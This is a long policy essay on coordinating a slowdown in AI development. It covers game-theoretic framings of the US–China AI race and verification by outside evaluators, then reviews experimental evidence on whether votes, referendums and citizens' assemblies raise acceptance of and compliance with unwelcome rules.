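Landemore and Tang see both races as stag hunts rather than prisoner's dilemmas, so they deny that only a world authority could stop either one. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Each could instead leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others. For AI, the stag is development slow enough to make safe, and the hare is a temporary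 lead. Landemore and Tang think a company or country that trusted its rivals would do better by developing slowly alongside them, because taking the lead might end in a disaster that ruined the leader as well.

If they are right, the players need assurance more than punishment. Landemore and Tang say assurance requires a way for each side to verify whether the others are keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness whom all sides believe. They regard the new evaluators as the beginning of verification. But the companies chose these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports give a rival company little reason to be reassured, and a rival government even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want their global assembly to be independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

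An earlier essay by Landemore, from August, describes how one might build up to such an assembly. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, which could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly convened by the United Nations. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained weight over decades. To discourage refusal, she would deny countries that stayed out access to joint safety research and preferential deals on chips.

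The threat of exclusion may matter more than the assembly. Tang compares AI to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which companies replaced only after the Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a date for phasing them out. The treaty also banned trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this ban turned the problem into one of coordination, in which each country wanted to join once enough others had. The substitutes were fairly cheap, and governments designed and enforced the ban. An assembly could recommend a similar ban for AI, but the countries that control the chip supply would have to carry it out.

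### What verification can do

Verification has an advantage over a mandate at home because it can change the payoffs on both sides. Suppose that, in the original table with no angry voters, inspectors have a chance q of catching a side that races while the other paces. If they catch it, the other side starts racing at once and both get 2. Secret racing is then worth 5 − 3q on average, which is less than the 4 that both get from pacing if q is more than 1/3. So inspectors who catch just over a third of cheats would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt for both governments, including one that holds no elections. If they caught half, each side should pace when it thought the chance that the other would pace was more than 2/3. That is the same threshold as with voters who impose a penalty of 2, but it now applies to both governments.

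Early experience with evaluators suggests that this will be difficult. The nonprofit METR used internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable worry, since the evidence that would best convince a competitor is often evidence the competitor could use. METR could still disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An American reader who trusts METR can accept its conclusions without seeing that evidence, but a Chinese official probably would not.

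### Washington and Beijing

The stag hunt describes two governments only if each would rather pace together than win alone. President Trump's public statements suggest the opposite preference. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he rejected calls for a slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means it, he would rather race while China paces than pace together, and better evidence that China was pacing would only make winning look easier.

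Landemore and Tang would presumably answer that he underestimates the danger, and this may be the real disagreement. Suppose racing alone would be worth 8 without a disaster and 0 with one. A president who put the chance of disaster at 3/8 would value racing alone at 5 and want to race. One who put the chance above 1/2 would value it at less than 4 and prefer to pace with China. An accident, or research that convinced officials in both countries, could therefore change both governments' preferences, while neither country's voters could change the other government's. Whether the two governments are in a stag hunt depends on what their leaders believe, so it can change when the leaders do.

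Amodei's position does not quite fit the stag hunt either. He wants the United States to hold talks with China, but he also wants to maintain export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and he has promised that pacing need not end the American lead. Beijing could easily conclude that Washington was still racing and was asking it to accept second place permanently.

China's preferences are harder to judge. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but a country that is behind has good reason to favour rules that restrain the country ahead. The two governments have given up very little in their agreements so far. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Amodei notes that in September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.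 A hotline might eventually help with assurance, but it would not limit either country's AI development.

The history of nuclear testing gives a discouraging example. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists organised by the Natural Resources Defense Council set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The United States kept testing because the Reagan administration wanted to develop new warheads, not because it lacked assurance that the Soviets had stopped. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

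### A witness that an authoritarian government would believe

That episode shows an authoritarian government can accept independent foreign witnesses. The Soviet Union also accepted official ones. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years while Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah. But both kinds of witness were experts who measured something definite, and in most cases they worked for the side that needed reassuring. A randomly chosen group of citizens could not tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden model. It would have to rely on the evaluators' reports, so it could not make up for evaluators whom Beijing distrusted.

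An assembly might do better at deciding how much risk is too much, partly because it would be independent of the companies. Chinese officials have used deliberation themselves. In 2005 the township of Zeguo, in Zhejiang province, gathered a random sample of residents to discuss which building projects to fund, and the local government largely followed their priorities. But the officials there had chosen the topic and could stop the process at any time. Chinese officials would not have that control over a global assembly. Chinese members might not feel free to criticise their government, and if the Chinese government helped to select them, American politicians would dismiss whatever they said.

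Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that leaders in many authoritarian states face consequences for backing down, because party or military elites can remove them. China's leaders could therefore face punishment at home for ignoring the result, but only if those elites cared about the commitment. A lottery-selected assembly abroad gives them no particular reason to care.

The organisations trying to build a global assembly have not yet solved this. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent assembly launched in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It was to start on climate and turn to AI in early 2026. None of those three countries could slow the leading developers much by itself. In September 2026 a related campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, was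 still designing community assemblies and seeking a place for citizens in international talks on AI.

### Would voters keep pacing alone?

The objection also assumes that voters will abandon a costly limit if other countries do not adopt it. Researchers have tested this assumption for climate change, where each country pays for its own emissions cuts but the whole world benefits.

Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for making cuts in fossil fuel use conditional on other countries' cuts. People were much more willing to respond to other countries' pollution with measures such as economic sanctions or public shaming, especially if the polluter was breaking a treaty.

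Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer reached a similar conclusion in *How robust is public support for unilateral climate policy?* (2015). In survey experiments in the United States and India, they found that support for climate policies a country adopts without waiting for others held up fairly well against the usual objections. In *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (2019), Liam Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer studied China and the United States, the two largest emitters, and found that news of other countries failing to keep their promises did little to reduce support for the agreement.

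Other experiments by the same researchers suggest that voters are less willing to act alone. In *Could revenue recycling make effective carbon taxation politically feasible?* (2019), Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer asked Germans and Americans to choose between carbon taxes that differed in their rate, in how the government used the revenue and in whether other countries had a similar tax. With the right use of revenue, a majority could support a tax of $50 to $70 a ton, but only if other industrialised countries adopted one too. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve had found in 2013 that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred climate agreements that more countries had joined. The most likely explanation is that people endorse action on principle whatever others do, but care more about what others do when they see a price. A costly AI safety restriction would also have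 a price, so public support for it may depend on what other countries do.

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that governments have adopted or dropped climate policies mostly because of domestic fights between industries that would lose and industries that would gain, and that worry about free-riding countries explains little. Critics have replied that the same record is consistent with free-riding, because a government that expects others to do nothing may never propose an ambitious policy. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right and AI resembles climate, "China wins" may mainly be an argument that companies use in domestic politics, and Olson's account of small, organised groups would matter more than game theory between states.

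AI is probably only partly like climate change. A country that cuts its emissions alone may lose some factories, but it does not expect a rival to gain a decisive military advantage as a result. The experiments also measured opinion about a shared problem. People who would forgive India or China for burning coal might not forgive their own government for letting China build a superintelligence first.

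Tingley and Tomz's finding about sanctions may be the more useful one for AI, because the United States already restricts the chips that China can buy. Sanctions encourage a rival to accept limits only if doing so would end the sanctions. Amodei recommends keeping chip controls in place whatever China does. That may slow Chinese companies, but it gives the Chinese government no reason to join a limit.

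## Experiments in which people vote on rules and then live under them

People may obey a rule more readily because they helped to choose it. This is hard to test with real laws, because a community that votes for a rule probably has more people who would have followed it anyway. Economists have tried to get around this by letting some groups vote on a rule and imposing the same rule on others. Their laboratory games record what players do when their own money is at stake, whereas classroom experiments in Sweden have recorded whether pupils say they accept a decision.

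### A fine that players could vote for

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, divided 276 undergraduates at Brown University into groups of four. The students first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each time against a random member of their group. If both players cooperated, they earned 50 points ($1) each, and if both defected, 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. Cooperation fell from 32% in the first round to 7% in the tenth.

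Each group then voted on whether to cut the 60 points to 48. The cut was in effect a fine of 12 points, or 24 cents, for defecting against someone who cooperated, though the instructions never called it a fine. It turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as angry voters do in the race between governments. Cooperating now earned 2 points more than defecting against a cooperator but 30 fewer against a defector, so it earned more on average only if the other player was at least about 94% likely to cooperate.

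After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won and the computer broke any tie. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether the fine applied to their group and whether their votes had decided it, but not how the votes had split. Then they played ten more rounds.

The override removes what economists call a selection effect, the tendency of people who would cooperate anyway to vote for the rule. Since everybody had voted, including those whose votes the computer ignored, the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way and now faced the same payoffs. The only systematic difference left between them was whether their group or the computer had chosen the fine. In the first round after the vote, the percentages who cooperated under the fine were:

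| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Voted against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| Everyone | 72% | 50% |

Among people who had voted for the fine, cooperation was 24 percentage points higher when the group chose it than when the computer did, and most of that gap lasted through all ten rounds. After allowing for selection, the researchers estimated that the fine raised cooperation by 50 points when the group chose it and by 36 when the computer did, so the group's choice made the fine about 40% more effective.

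People who had voted against the fine behaved the same at first whether their group or the computer had chosen it. In a few of the later rounds they cooperated more if their group had chosen it, but this was partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters of the fine, and the difference faded towards the end. Only 17 of these opponents were in groups that chose the fine, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect. Still, it gives little support to the idea that people comply more readily with a rule they opposed if it was adopted by a fair vote.

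Players also learn from a vote in favour that other members of their group wanted the fine, which might by itself make cooperation seem safer. To check this, the researchers ran more sessions in 2009 with 148 new students, in which the computer imposed the fine on most groups and told players whether at least two members had voted for it. Among supporters who knew that at least two members had voted for the fine, 62.5% cooperated, compared with 82% in the groups that had chosen it themselves. The researchers concluded that this information explained only about a fifth of the effect. They suggested that choosing a rule together may strengthen a norm of cooperation or give players a common signal to start cooperating.

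Almost half the students voted against a fine that could have made everyone better off. Students with higher maths scores were more likely to vote for it. *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions*, Dal Bó's review of this research, reports a further experiment suggesting that support for useful rules may depend on how well people understand their situation. That is a point in favour of mini-publics, which give people time to study an issue before they decide.

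### When the effect disappears

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, reanalysed the Brown data with a method that does not require knowing how people in the overridden groups voted. In groups that chose the fine, 80% of its supporters and 40% of its opponents cooperated. Supporters made up 75% of these groups but only 53% of all voters. Giving each side its share of the whole population produces an estimate of what a typical set of players would have done:

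0.53 × 80% + 0.47 × 40% ≈ 61%

Cooperation under the imposed fine was 48%, which leaves an effect of 13 points. Selection therefore accounted for about 9 points of the raw 22-point gap. The effect was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.04), but not when the 2009 sessions were left out (p = 0.07).

They then tried a different task with 216 students at the University of York. The students had 20 minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers, and could browse the internet instead. They were in groups of three, and some groups voted on whether their members would get a flat £8 or 25p for each correct answer. The computer chose for the rest. Students on the piece rate averaged 48 correct answers if their group had voted for it and 41 if the computer had imposed it. But the people who voted for the piece rate were also better at earning money under it. Once the researchers corrected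 for this, the difference fell to 3.5 answers, too small to distinguish from chance.

In the Brown game, a player's best choice depended on what the others did, while in the York game each student's pay depended only on that student's own work. The researchers suspect that voting works mainly by changing what people expect of one another. This explanation fits an earlier experiment by Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews, which found that voting on a pay scheme improved performance when each worker's pay depended on how well the others did.

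If this explanation is right, voting should help most with rules that people will keep only if they expect others to keep them. Many limits on AI are like that, because companies are racing each other and so are countries.

### Weak penalties and strong ones

Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld asked whether a vote can make up for a weak penalty. They put students at the University of St. Gallen in groups of three and gave each student 20 points to keep or put into a common pot. Each point in the pot gave every member of the group half a point. The group earned the most if everyone put in all their points, but each student could earn more by keeping their own.

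In some groups a law required full contributions. A student who kept all 20 points under this law gained 10 compared with contributing them, so a fine of more than 10 should deter a selfish player and a smaller one should not. The severe law imposed a fine of 14 points and the mild law a fine of only 4. The researchers imposed the laws on 42 students and let another 60 vote on them. These are the average contributions in Tyran and Feld's 2002 working paper, as a share of the maximum:

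| | No law | Mild law | Severe law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers decided | 30% | 38% | 93% |
| Group voted the law in | – | 64% | 96% |
| Group voted the law down | – | 22% | 15% |

The mild law made little difference when the researchers imposed it but raised contributions to 64% when the group had voted for it. The published article, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), reports the same pattern and attributes the effect to people's expectations of each other. In the working paper, students expected the other two group members to contribute about a quarter of their points if neither had voted for the mild law and nearly everything if both had. Those who expected more from the others gave more. This is close to Margaret Levi's idea of contingent consent.

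When the mild law passed, its opponents obeyed it about as well as its supporters, contributing 68% compared with 62%. This is more encouraging about people who lose a vote than the Brown result, where opponents of the fine did not respond to the fact that their group had chosen it. But the finding rests on at most 12 opponents, because only 12 groups passed the mild law and a group of three that passes a law has at most one opponent. Some of them may have opposed the fine because they were willing to contribute without it.

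The severe law produced nearly full compliance with or without a vote, so a government that can catch violators and punish them heavily may gain little extra compliance by holding a referendum. The Sanders–Casar bill on superintelligence also has very heavy penalties, and Tyran and Feld's evidence suggests that most of the compliance with it would come from those penalties. A vote might make such a law easier to pass or keep, which they did not study. The fines in their experiment also fell automatically on every violator, whereas an AI regulator would first have to find a forbidden training run. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine falls from 14 points to 7, too little to deter a selfish player.

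Groups that rejected a law contributed slightly less than groups that never had the choice, although the difference could have been chance. Tyran and Feld think that a vote against a law may lead people to expect less cooperation. If so, supporters of an AI limit could end up worse off after losing a referendum, because each company would have new evidence that its rivals were under no public pressure to hold back.

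Social pressure can also support a weak law. In an experiment in *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement*, mild legal penalties partly replaced the social sanctions that players imposed on one another, but they still raised compliance and reduced the cost of enforcement.

### From three or four players to a country

In a group of three, if each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no, a player has a 50% chance of deciding the result. In the Brown groups the chance was about 37%, and in a national referendum it is practically zero. If voters obey a rule because they feel they personally chose it, the effect of voting should shrink greatly in a large country. If they obey it because the result shows what others will do, a referendum with a large majority might work as well as a vote among three people, as Tyran and Feld hope. Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear how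 far their findings apply to whole states, and think they are more useful for villages, workplaces and other small groups.

The players were also voting on a rule for themselves, so a yes vote was evidence that the voter would cooperate. A vote by the American public is much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would obey a limit if Anthropic did. The closest equivalent to these games would be a vote among the AI companies, with a fine for breaking the agreement. If the experiments carry over, such a vote might make even a modest fine effective, though the companies that voted no might not change their behaviour.

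The stakes were small and the games short. The Brown students earned about $25 for little more than half an hour. Some people who would give up a few cents to honour a group decision would not give up a billion dollars, and a company's managers also answer to shareholders who took no part in the vote. The players also had no way to try to get the rule repealed. Each Brown group voted once and played ten rounds under the result, while Tyran and Feld's students played a single round. To test durability, researchers would have to let the losers spend some of their points on a campaign and then hold a second vote. Mancur Olson's theory predicts that a few players with a lot to gain from repeal would usually outspend the rest.

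### Votes in Indonesian and Afghan villages

Field experiments involve larger communities and real public money. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, worked with 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for infrastructure grants. Each village proposed one general project, such as a road or an irrigation system, and women proposed a second. Seventeen randomly chosen villages selected their proposals by plebiscite, and the other 32 did so at the usual meetings, where representatives decided. The villages had an average population of 2,200. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, while turnout in the plebiscites was 79%.

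The plebiscites made villagers more satisfied with the programme without changing the general projects much. Roads and bridges were about 60% of the general proposals under both methods. But satisfaction was 13 percentage points higher in the plebiscite villages, and people there were more likely to call the chosen project fair. The share who said they would contribute labour, money or materials was also 17 points higher. Olken found similar effects after controlling for the project's type and location and for whether it was what the respondent had wanted, so the voting itself probably produced most of the gain.

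Only women could vote on the women's project, and satisfaction with it rose among women but hardly at all among men. This supports Olken's view that satisfaction rose because people took part. It is less encouraging for citizens' assemblies, because it suggests that people may gain little satisfaction from a vote they can't take part in. However, the sample was small, at five households per village, and men may have been less satisfied because they cared less about the project.

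Villagers had only said they intended to contribute. Olken did not track the villages through construction, and a funding committee later approved only about a quarter of the projects. The plebiscites did not raise approval of the village head or the president, so any added legitimacy was limited to the programme.

*Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) reports a similar trial in 250 Afghan villages that were receiving development grants, typically of about $30,000. Half the villages chose projects by secret-ballot referendum, and in the other half an elected council decided after a meeting open to everyone. On average, 251 people voted in the referendums and 143 attended the meetings, where council members did most of the talking. In about a third of the monitored meetings, the council alone made the final choice.

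Roughly a year after construction began, a much longer period than any laboratory game covers, both men and women in the referendum villages were more satisfied with their leaders and the local economy. But the referendums also reduced local elites' influence over which project came first, so villagers may have been happier because they got more of what they wanted. This trial can't separate that effect, known as outcome favourability, from the effect of voting as well as Olken's can. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017), in *Direct democracy and resource allocation*, found no systematic evidence that choosing projects by referendum increased their average impact.

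Both trials concern how to spend money from outside the village. The losers got a road when they wanted a well, or a well on the far side of the village, so they were disappointed but sacrificed little. Nobody had to give up a business or obey a prohibition. The results are good evidence that people like to vote and may view the outcome more favorably afterwards, but weak evidence that a vote would lead people to accept a serious loss.

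### Swiss taxes

In some Swiss cantons citizens can vote directly on budgets, while in others they mostly leave these to their representatives. Werner Pommerehne and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann compared cantons in 1996, estimating tax evasion from the gap between the income people declared and the income recorded in the national accounts. They found less evasion where voters had direct control over budgets. The economist Bruno Frey similarly concluded in 1998 that cantons with more democratic participation had less tax evasion.

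Unlike in the experiments, taxpayers in these studies gave up real money, the rules lasted for years, and opponents could campaign against them. But nobody assigned direct democracy to cantons at random. As Dal Bó and colleagues point out, some unobserved factor could explain both the participation and the behaviour. Trust among residents, for example, might lead to both strong voting rights and honest tax returns, and the voting might add nothing. The same doubt applies to a study of 48 irrigation communities in southern India, where farmers broke fewer water rules if they had written the rules themselves.

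Feld and Frey later found another possible explanation in how Swiss tax officials behaved. In cantons with stronger popular rights, the authorities treated taxpayers more respectfully and were less quick to suspect them of cheating when they declared too little. Under Tom Tyler's theory, that treatment alone would improve compliance. If respectful treatment explains the Swiss pattern, the benefit comes from years of dealing with officials who have to answer to voters, and a single referendum on AI could not reproduce it.

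## Experiments on accepting an unwelcome decision

The players in the voting games chose a rule for themselves and then lived under it. Most people affected by a national limit on AI would only read that a parliament, an assembly or the voters had decided something, and some of them would dislike it. Political scientists imitate this situation with scenario experiments, which usually run as follows:

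1. Participants read about a proposal and say whether they favour it.
2. They read that there are several ways to settle the matter, such as a referendum, a council vote or a ruling by experts.
3. They read who decided and what the outcome was. The researchers pick the procedure at random, and sometimes the outcome too.
4. They rate how fair the process was and how willing they are to accept the decision.

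Because the experiments assign the procedure at random, losers who read about a referendum should otherwise resemble losers who read about experts, and any difference in their answers should come from the procedure. The second step is meant to make people think about the procedure before they judge it. News reports rarely do this, so the experiments probably give procedure more weight than it has in ordinary life.

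### Winning and losing in Sweden

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 28 experiments from Sweden. Eighteen used scenarios, mostly about banning religious symbols in schools. In nine, school classes received real money. The last presented a scenario to a random sample of 1,001 adults. The first 27 came from 12 rounds of data collection and many share participants, so they are not fully independent.

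The researchers traced acceptance along four paths:

- Path A runs from the procedure to how fair people think it was.
- Path B runs from perceived fairness to acceptance.
- Path C runs from outcome favourability to perceived fairness, because winners find the same process fairer than losers do.
- Path D runs from outcome favourability directly to acceptance.

Procedural fairness theory concerns paths A and B, but most earlier studies had measured only one of them. A government can change only the procedure, so its gain in acceptance is A multiplied by B, which is small if either path is weak.

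In the first experiment, 312 adults, recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station, read that either voters in a referendum or expert administrators had decided whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. With every scale running from 0 to 1, path A was 0.285, B was 0.378, C was 0.196 and D was 0.323. The referendum therefore raised acceptance through perceived fairness by

0.285 × 0.378 ≈ 0.108

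and a tiny direct effect of −0.011 brought the total to 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by

0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 ≈ 0.397

On the seven-point scale that participants filled in, a referendum was worth about 0.6 points and winning about 2.4.

Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the outcome as about twice that of the procedure, but the gap was larger in most of their experiments. The outcome significantly affected acceptance in all 27 main experiments, and the procedure did so in only seven. The outcome had at least twice the effect of the procedure in 26 of the 27, and often four or five times. In the exception, the researchers openly cheated by making some classes vote again after the researchers' preferred side had lost. Acceptance was 0.135 lower in those classes, so visibly rigging a vote may reduce acceptance more than most improvements to a fair vote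 increase it.

Many of those improvements had no significant effect on acceptance, which was similar whether people voted secretly or openly, whether the debate was calm or spiteful, and whether representatives were chosen by election or by lottery. The random sample of adults read about a local ban on begging, then a heated issue in Sweden, and rated a referendum fairer than a council vote by 0.123. But the referendum raised their acceptance by only 0.024, which could easily be due to chance, while getting the outcome they wanted raised it by 0.416.

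### School classes and a school dispute

In the classroom experiments, each class received about $290 on average, to be given to Doctors Without Borders or spent on a celebration. Depending on the experiment, the students voted, representatives decided or an adult did. Students who got their way were more willing to accept the decision than those who didn't, but the gap averaged only about 0.21, compared with 0.39 in the scenarios. When other students merely imagined the same choice about money, the gap was more than 0.5. So scenarios may exaggerate how much a small loss matters, perhaps because the students in the real classes had to keep sharing a room with the people who had outvoted them.

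*The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs* (Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam, 2012) examined 12 of these classes, with 215 students, more closely. Either the class voted or the teacher decided, with or without a discussion first. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the fairness of the process at 3.6 when the teacher decided without a discussion, 4.8 when the teacher decided after a discussion, and about 6 when the class voted, with or without a discussion. The effect seemed to come from the students' feeling that they had influenced the decision, since their opinion of the decision's quality explained none of it. This is discouraging for an assembly, because people outside it have no such influence.

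Yet in what appear to be the same 12 classes, Esaiasson and colleagues found that students saw a vote as far fairer than a teacher's ruling but were no more willing to accept the resulting decision. The step from perceived legitimacy to acceptance is therefore the weak one in getting from participation to a lasting rule.

In *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016) studied a real dispute over schools in an affluent Swedish municipality they call Suburbia. After the 2010 local elections, the council proposed a reorganisation that would affect nearly 700 children. The researchers surveyed 214 parents who had signed a petition against it, before and after the council's decision. The council compromised, sparing about half of the protesting families. Before the decision, 95% of the parents viewed the plan negatively. Afterwards, 47% were satisfied and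 53% were still negative.

The satisfied parents became more content with local democracy, while the others' opinion of it hardly changed, although they had all watched the same council follow the same process. Parents who liked the result also thought the politicians had listened. To protect the parents' privacy, the researchers did not record whose schools were spared, so they had to treat a parent's satisfaction as a sign that their school had been. Even so, the study provides rare evidence about a burden that a government actually imposed.

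The same researchers gave 975 Swedes a scenario about immigration policy in which politicians sometimes followed a public debate closely before deciding. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' willingness to comply rose by 3.1 points when they got the outcome they preferred and by 1.2 points when the politicians had followed the debate closely. Whether the decision matched what participants believed most citizens wanted made no difference once the researchers controlled for each person's own preference. A government that defended a limit on AI by pointing to polls might therefore do little to win over people who disagreed with the majority.

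### Irish voters who always lost

Even if losing matters more than procedure, a better procedure might still make the losers more willing to accept a decision, and they are the people a government has to win over. To test this, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish adults in the winter of 2020–21 whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, financed by higher taxes and replacing most welfare benefits. Each participant then read that the final decision was the opposite of what they had preferred.

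A third of the participants read that parliament or the voters had decided without a mini-public. Another third read that a mini-public had recommended the outcome they opposed and that parliament or the voters had followed its advice. The rest read that a mini-public had agreed with them but parliament or the voters had overruled it. Ireland suited the experiment because its assemblies on abortion and other issues had made many voters familiar with mini-publics.

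On average, involving a mini-public raised acceptance by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gain was 0.58 when the final decision followed its advice and 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero, when it did not. A referendum raised acceptance by 1.15 compared with a vote in parliament. These are the average scores for acceptance, calculated from the researchers' regression:

| | Parliament decided | Voters decided in a referendum |
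|---|---|---|
| No mini-public | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Mini-public, advice followed | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Mini-public, advice overruled | 5.6 | 7.0 |

Even people who disliked the decision and read that parliament alone had made it scored above the middle of the acceptance scale. A mini-public raised acceptance by 0.8 when parliament followed its advice, but by only about 0.3 when added to a referendum, though Germann and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was due to chance. They had expected people to mind less if voters overruled a mini-public than if politicians did, but found no significant difference. Overruling a mini-public mostly just wasted the effort of holding one, since it made people no angrier than if there had been none.

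Governments often overrule mini-publics, as the French government did with many proposals from its climate convention. These experiments don't yet show what happens if a government does so repeatedly, but there are signs that it could do harm. In a similar experiment on transport policy in Belgium, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere found that ignoring a mini-public could leave people less satisfied than never having held one. The damage was greater when politicians rejected both of its recommendations rather than one.

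Among participants who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or less out of 10, a mini-public made a clear difference, especially if the final decision followed its advice. Among those with more trust, a mini-public made no difference and a referendum made only a small one. This is encouraging for advocates of participation, since distrustful citizens are probably the most likely to reject a new rule. But a mini-public adds little in a country or social group where people already trust the government to decide.

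In earlier scenario experiments in the Netherlands, Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien found that involving a mini-public made both winners and losers see a decision as fairer. Parliament always followed the mini-public's advice in their scenarios, so the Irish results suggest that they measured the best case.

### Who sits in the assembly

The Irish participants read about a mini-public made up of randomly selected people. Real mini-publics are less random, because most people who are invited decline. Only 3% of those invited to Belgium's G1000 assembly agreed to attend, and only 7% of those invited to an assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia did. An assembly on AI would probably attract people who already had strong views about it.

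Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* tested how much this matters. In late 2022, 1,308 Irish adults read about the same basic income proposal, and the decision again always went against them. This time parliament made every decision, and when there was a mini-public, it always recommended the outcome the participant opposed. Some participants read that the mini-public closely mirrored the adult population. Others read that it had too many university graduates, or too many people who had disagreed with the participant from the start.

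On a scale from 0 to 1, a representative mini-public raised acceptance by 0.17 compared with parliament deciding alone. When people with the opposite view were over-represented by 5 percentage points, the gain fell to 0.08, and at 20 points it disappeared. Over-representing graduates by 5 points cut the gain to 0.05. Graduates objected to this about as much as everyone else, which suggests they did not simply want more people like themselves in the mini-public.

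The gain from a representative mini-public was about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly twice the gain in the matching part of the earlier Irish experiment. Participants in the second experiment may have responded more strongly because they were told explicitly that the mini-public mirrored the population. Few organisers could guarantee this, because they rarely balance their samples by opinion, and in a group of 100, chance alone could easily produce an imbalance of 5 points on an issue that divides the country evenly.

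Most people never learn about such imbalances. An Irish assembly that met from 2016 to 2018 had too many educated and middle-class members, but the Irish media hardly discussed it. Opponents of a limit on AI, though, would have good reason to bring up a similar imbalance and could easily do so.

An experiment in Luxembourg suggests that the attack might not work on everybody. In 2022 the government convened a climate assembly of 60 people, and researchers told a representative panel of residents facts about its membership. For example, 80% of the members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population. None of the six facts tested significantly changed how willing people were, on average, to accept the recommendations of such an assembly. But residents who had earlier been ready to accept them became less willing when they learned that government supporters or people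 with strong environmental views were over-represented. Those who had been doubtful became more willing, from 5.9 to 6.4 out of 10, when they learned that the assembly had the right share of Luxembourg nationals.

These differences between groups could be partly due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons. The assembly had also not yet published any recommendations, so nobody had lost anything. An imbalance in membership probably matters more to people once they are looking for a reason to reject the result.

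In a Finnish experiment, a citizens' jury's recommendations affected public trust in it more than its procedures did. Finland's environment ministry had asked the jury's 33 members in 2021 to comment on proposed climate measures. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, gave 2,992 Finns different descriptions of the jury. Learning that university researchers had organised it, that its members were representatively selected or that they had questioned experts did not raise overall trust in it. Reading one of its recommendations raised trust by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

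Himmelroos and colleagues attribute more than half of the variation in trust to reading the recommendation, but by their own figures all four kinds of information together account for only about 1%. The recommendation was also easy to like, because it called for cheaper climate-friendly food through subsidies and tax cuts and opposed any artificial rise in food prices. The jury had criticised some of the ministry's other proposals, but the researchers chose one it supported to avoid confusing people. Their result fits the Swedish view that people judge a process by its outcome, and it does not show that a jury could make an expensive measure acceptable.

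### Issues that matter to people

A limit on AI might affect some people's work or, as they see it, their survival. Evidence conflicts on whether procedure matters more or less when the stakes are high.

In March 2011, shortly before a state election in Rhineland-Palatinate, researchers asked 613 German voters about decisions on nuclear energy, school graduation and religious education. Each participant read that a party, a cross-party majority in parliament, an expert committee or a popular vote had made the decision. After allowing for whether people agreed with the decision, the researchers found that a popular vote was no more acceptable on average than a decision by parties. But it was about 6.5% more acceptable among people who thought the issue very important, and about 5% less acceptable among those who thought it least important. The Fukushima nuclear accident had begun less than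 two weeks earlier, but the pattern also held on the other issues.

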